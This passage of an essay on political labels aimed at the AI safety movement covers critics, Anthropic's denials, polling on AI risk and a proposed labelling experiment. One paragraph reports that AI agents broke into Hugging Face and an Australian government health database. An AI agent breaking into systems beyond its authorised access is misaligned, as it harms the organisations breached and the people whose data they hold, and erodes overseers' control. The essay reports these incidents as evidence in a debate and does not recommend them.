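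Connor Williams, who wants the AI industry restrained, raised a different objection. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. This is a more serious version of the charge about machine minds. Soares and Bostrom have both said that never building advanced AI would be a tragedy, and many people who came through the movement work for the companies building it, so someone who wants a permanent ban has reason to look for other allies.

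Criticism continued after the elections. On 5 December, Scharpf (2026) pointed out in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that effective altruists had not invented cost-effective philanthropy. Scharpf is an economist trained in international development, a field that measured the effects of aid long before 2011.

### The populist right and "transhumanist"

Some of Trump's supporters attack the AI industry with a different label, "transhumanism". Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, hosts the programme *War Room*, and Joe Allen has served as its editor for transhumanism. Allen's book *Dark Aeon* (2023), which has a foreword by Bannon, presents transhumanism as a spiritual rival to Christianity and a plan to merge people with machines. Bannon and Allen apply the label to the whole industry, whether a company's leaders warn about AI or celebrate it.

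Thomas's definition requires a person to advocate radical enhancement of human beings, so this is accurate for Musk and a few others but not for most people who work in AI. Like the TESCREAL argument, it treats the beliefs of some founders as the purpose of an industry, though Gebru and Torres write from the left and object to eugenics, while Allen objects on religious grounds.

Bannon's policy is close to that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Earlier that year he had fought a proposal, supported by Sacks, to stop American states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Republican voters could therefore hear Sacks accuse people who fear AI of being part of a scheme,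 and hear Bannon make the same accusation against the people building it.

| Critic | Label | Main complaint | Where AI safety falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Doomer | Wants rules that would hold America back | The main target |
| Author of the memo | Effective altruist | Puts foreigners, animals and machines before Americans | A product of the movement |
| Gyauch-Lewis | Effective altruist | Justifies the wealth and power of Silicon Valley | Part of a philosophy for the rich |
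| Torres | Effective altruist | A cult that helped create Anthropic | Inside the cult |
| Connor Williams | Effective altruist | Too close to AI companies to stop them | A good cause that needs other leaders |
| Bannon and Allen | Transhumanist | Wants to merge people with machines | Divided between allies who want a ban and opponents who build AI |

*The Economist* was much friendlier. Its article of 1 October described how effective altruism had "conquered the world". Like the memo, it described the movement as having great influence, but it treated that influence as an achievement.

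### How the people labelled responded

Anthropic's leaders have mostly rejected the label "effective altruist". Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that guide the company's models, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

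These statements are probably true as statements about identity. They do not deny the friendships, the early investors or the shared worry about AI, which Time and others have documented. Someone can give money on GiveWell's advice, marry one of its founders and fear AI for the same reasons as effective altruists, without calling herself one. But when a denial covers only the name, critics can easily point to the ties and make the denial look like concealment. Such a denial also suggests that the name is shameful, which is unhelpful to people who still use it.

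In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026), published on 20 October, Singer defended the name but distanced himself from one of its associations, writing, "I am not an AI doomer." He contrasted the movement's record of saving lives with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also said that effective altruists had inspired the leaders of AI laboratories to call for a slower pace. The memo had made much the same claim about the "pipeline", but it blamed the movement for this influence while Singer gave it credit.

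Singer argued that events had proved the movement right about AI. A decade earlier, effective altruists had warned that AI might not follow people's wishes, and by that autumn OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into an Australian government health database. Anthropic had investigated similar incidents with its own models. These incidents support the claim that companies cannot yet reliably control their agents, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, which would require agents that people could not stop after losing control of them.

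Abi Olvera, a former American diplomat who joined effective altruism years ago, thought its loudest minority had come to represent it. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), she wrote that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone, and that much of the movement was staying silent. Her account fits the surveys, in which even members overestimated how extreme their colleagues were.

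The label kept spreading despite denials. A reader who replied to Singer, on a page where most people would probably sympathise, worried about "the EAs running tech companies" and their "alternating cycles of utopia, warnings, and self-flagellation".

Researchers and officials had also been renaming their field and its institutions. Yudkowsky moved from "Friendly AI" to "alignment". When companies began to use "AI safety" for training chatbots to be polite, some people who worried about extinction adopted the half-joking term "AI notkilleveryoneism". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later. "Security" may appeal to officials who associate "safety" with censorship, but the British change also narrowed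 the institute's work, excluding the harms that Silva and Oduro say the field neglects.

A new name does little to protect an organisation that critics already know. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but when Scribner wrote about it ten months later, he introduced it by its old name and called it "EA-linked".

### What the public thinks of the danger

The administration's campaign did not visibly reduce public concern about AI. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. Quinnipiac University found in September that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll (Associated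 Press and University of Chicago) published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties.

None of these figures shows by itself that concern had grown. Two polls from spring 2023, when the open letter calling for a pause was in the news, are useful for comparison.

| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
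| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61% agreed |
| Politico | September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% said too fast, 8% too slow |

The 2023 polls took place within weeks of each other and differ by 15 percentage points, probably in large part because of their wording. A person may agree with "could threaten civilisation" without being worried, because it is only a claim about what is possible. Comparing YouGov's figure with Politico's would suggest that alarm had risen by 17 points in three years, while starting from the Reuters/Ipsos figure would suggest a rise of only two. "Moderate risk" is also vague, since one person might mean a chance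 of one in a hundred and another a chance of one in three.

Polls that repeat the same question are more informative. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025. Most of the increase came soon after the launch of ChatGPT, well before anyone in government was talking about doomers.

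### How many people know the label?

Fewer people had an opinion about effective altruism than about AI. In 2022 Rethink Priorities estimated that 6.7% of American adults had heard of effective altruism by a generous standard, and 2.6% by a stricter one that required some sign they knew what it was. Bankman-Fried's trial and the events of September 2026 have presumably raised both figures, but many people who saw the slogan the Defense Department posted were probably learning the name for the first time.

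Singer cites a finding from *The Economist* that most people familiar with effective altruism's principles support the movement, and he contrasts this with Trump's poor approval ratings. The comparison is unfair to Trump because nearly every American has a view of the president, while people who have learned what effective altruism stands for are more likely than others to be sympathetic to it. The finding may also come from a small sample. If 7% of the 1,000 people in a typical poll knew the movement, only 70 answers would count, and the margin of error would be about 12 points.

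### Did the label change anyone's mind?

Polls from that autumn cannot show whether the attacks on doomers changed how much people worried about AI, because too much else happened at the same time. Within about two weeks, Americans heard that AI agents had attacked other companies, that a researcher had resigned in alarm, that four of the industry's leaders wanted to slow down, and that the president considered all of it a hoax. An election campaign was also under way. If worry rose by five points over the month, the incidents and warnings could have added eight points and the attacks on doomers taken away three. The attacks could also have had no effect, or even have added a point or two by alerting people who dislike Trump to the danger.

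Comparing Republicans with Democrats would help only a little. If worry had risen less among Republicans, Trump's posts might be the reason, or Republicans might have seen less news about the cyberattacks.

Experiments can separate the effect of a label from the effect of events because researchers randomly assign who sees which version. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, varied the content of headlines about AI, but not the speaker. Studies on other subjects suggest that labels and messengers can matter a good deal when people take their cue from a party. Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2011 that 60% of Republicans thought "climate change" was real, but only 44% thought "global warming" was. The wording made almost no difference among Democrats. In experiments the psychologist Geoffrey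 Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy mainly by its content until they learned which party supported it, and then mostly followed their party.

These results suggest that the label "effective altruist" could matter more in the AI debate later than it did in September. Climate change had divided the American parties for years before Schuldt and his colleagues did their study, whereas majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. Forlini reports a fear that the attacks could destroy the emerging agreement on AI rules. A label that most people don't recognise cannot destroy it quickly, but a president could teach his supporters what to think of the label by repeating it.

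A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a label makes people trust a speaker less, and which people. Researchers could show participants the same warning about AI, attributed at random to a computer scientist, an AI safety researcher, an effective altruist or the head of an AI company. Half of each group would first read that the president calls such fears a hoax. With 500 people for each version, the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Narrowing that to three would take more than 2,000 people for each version.
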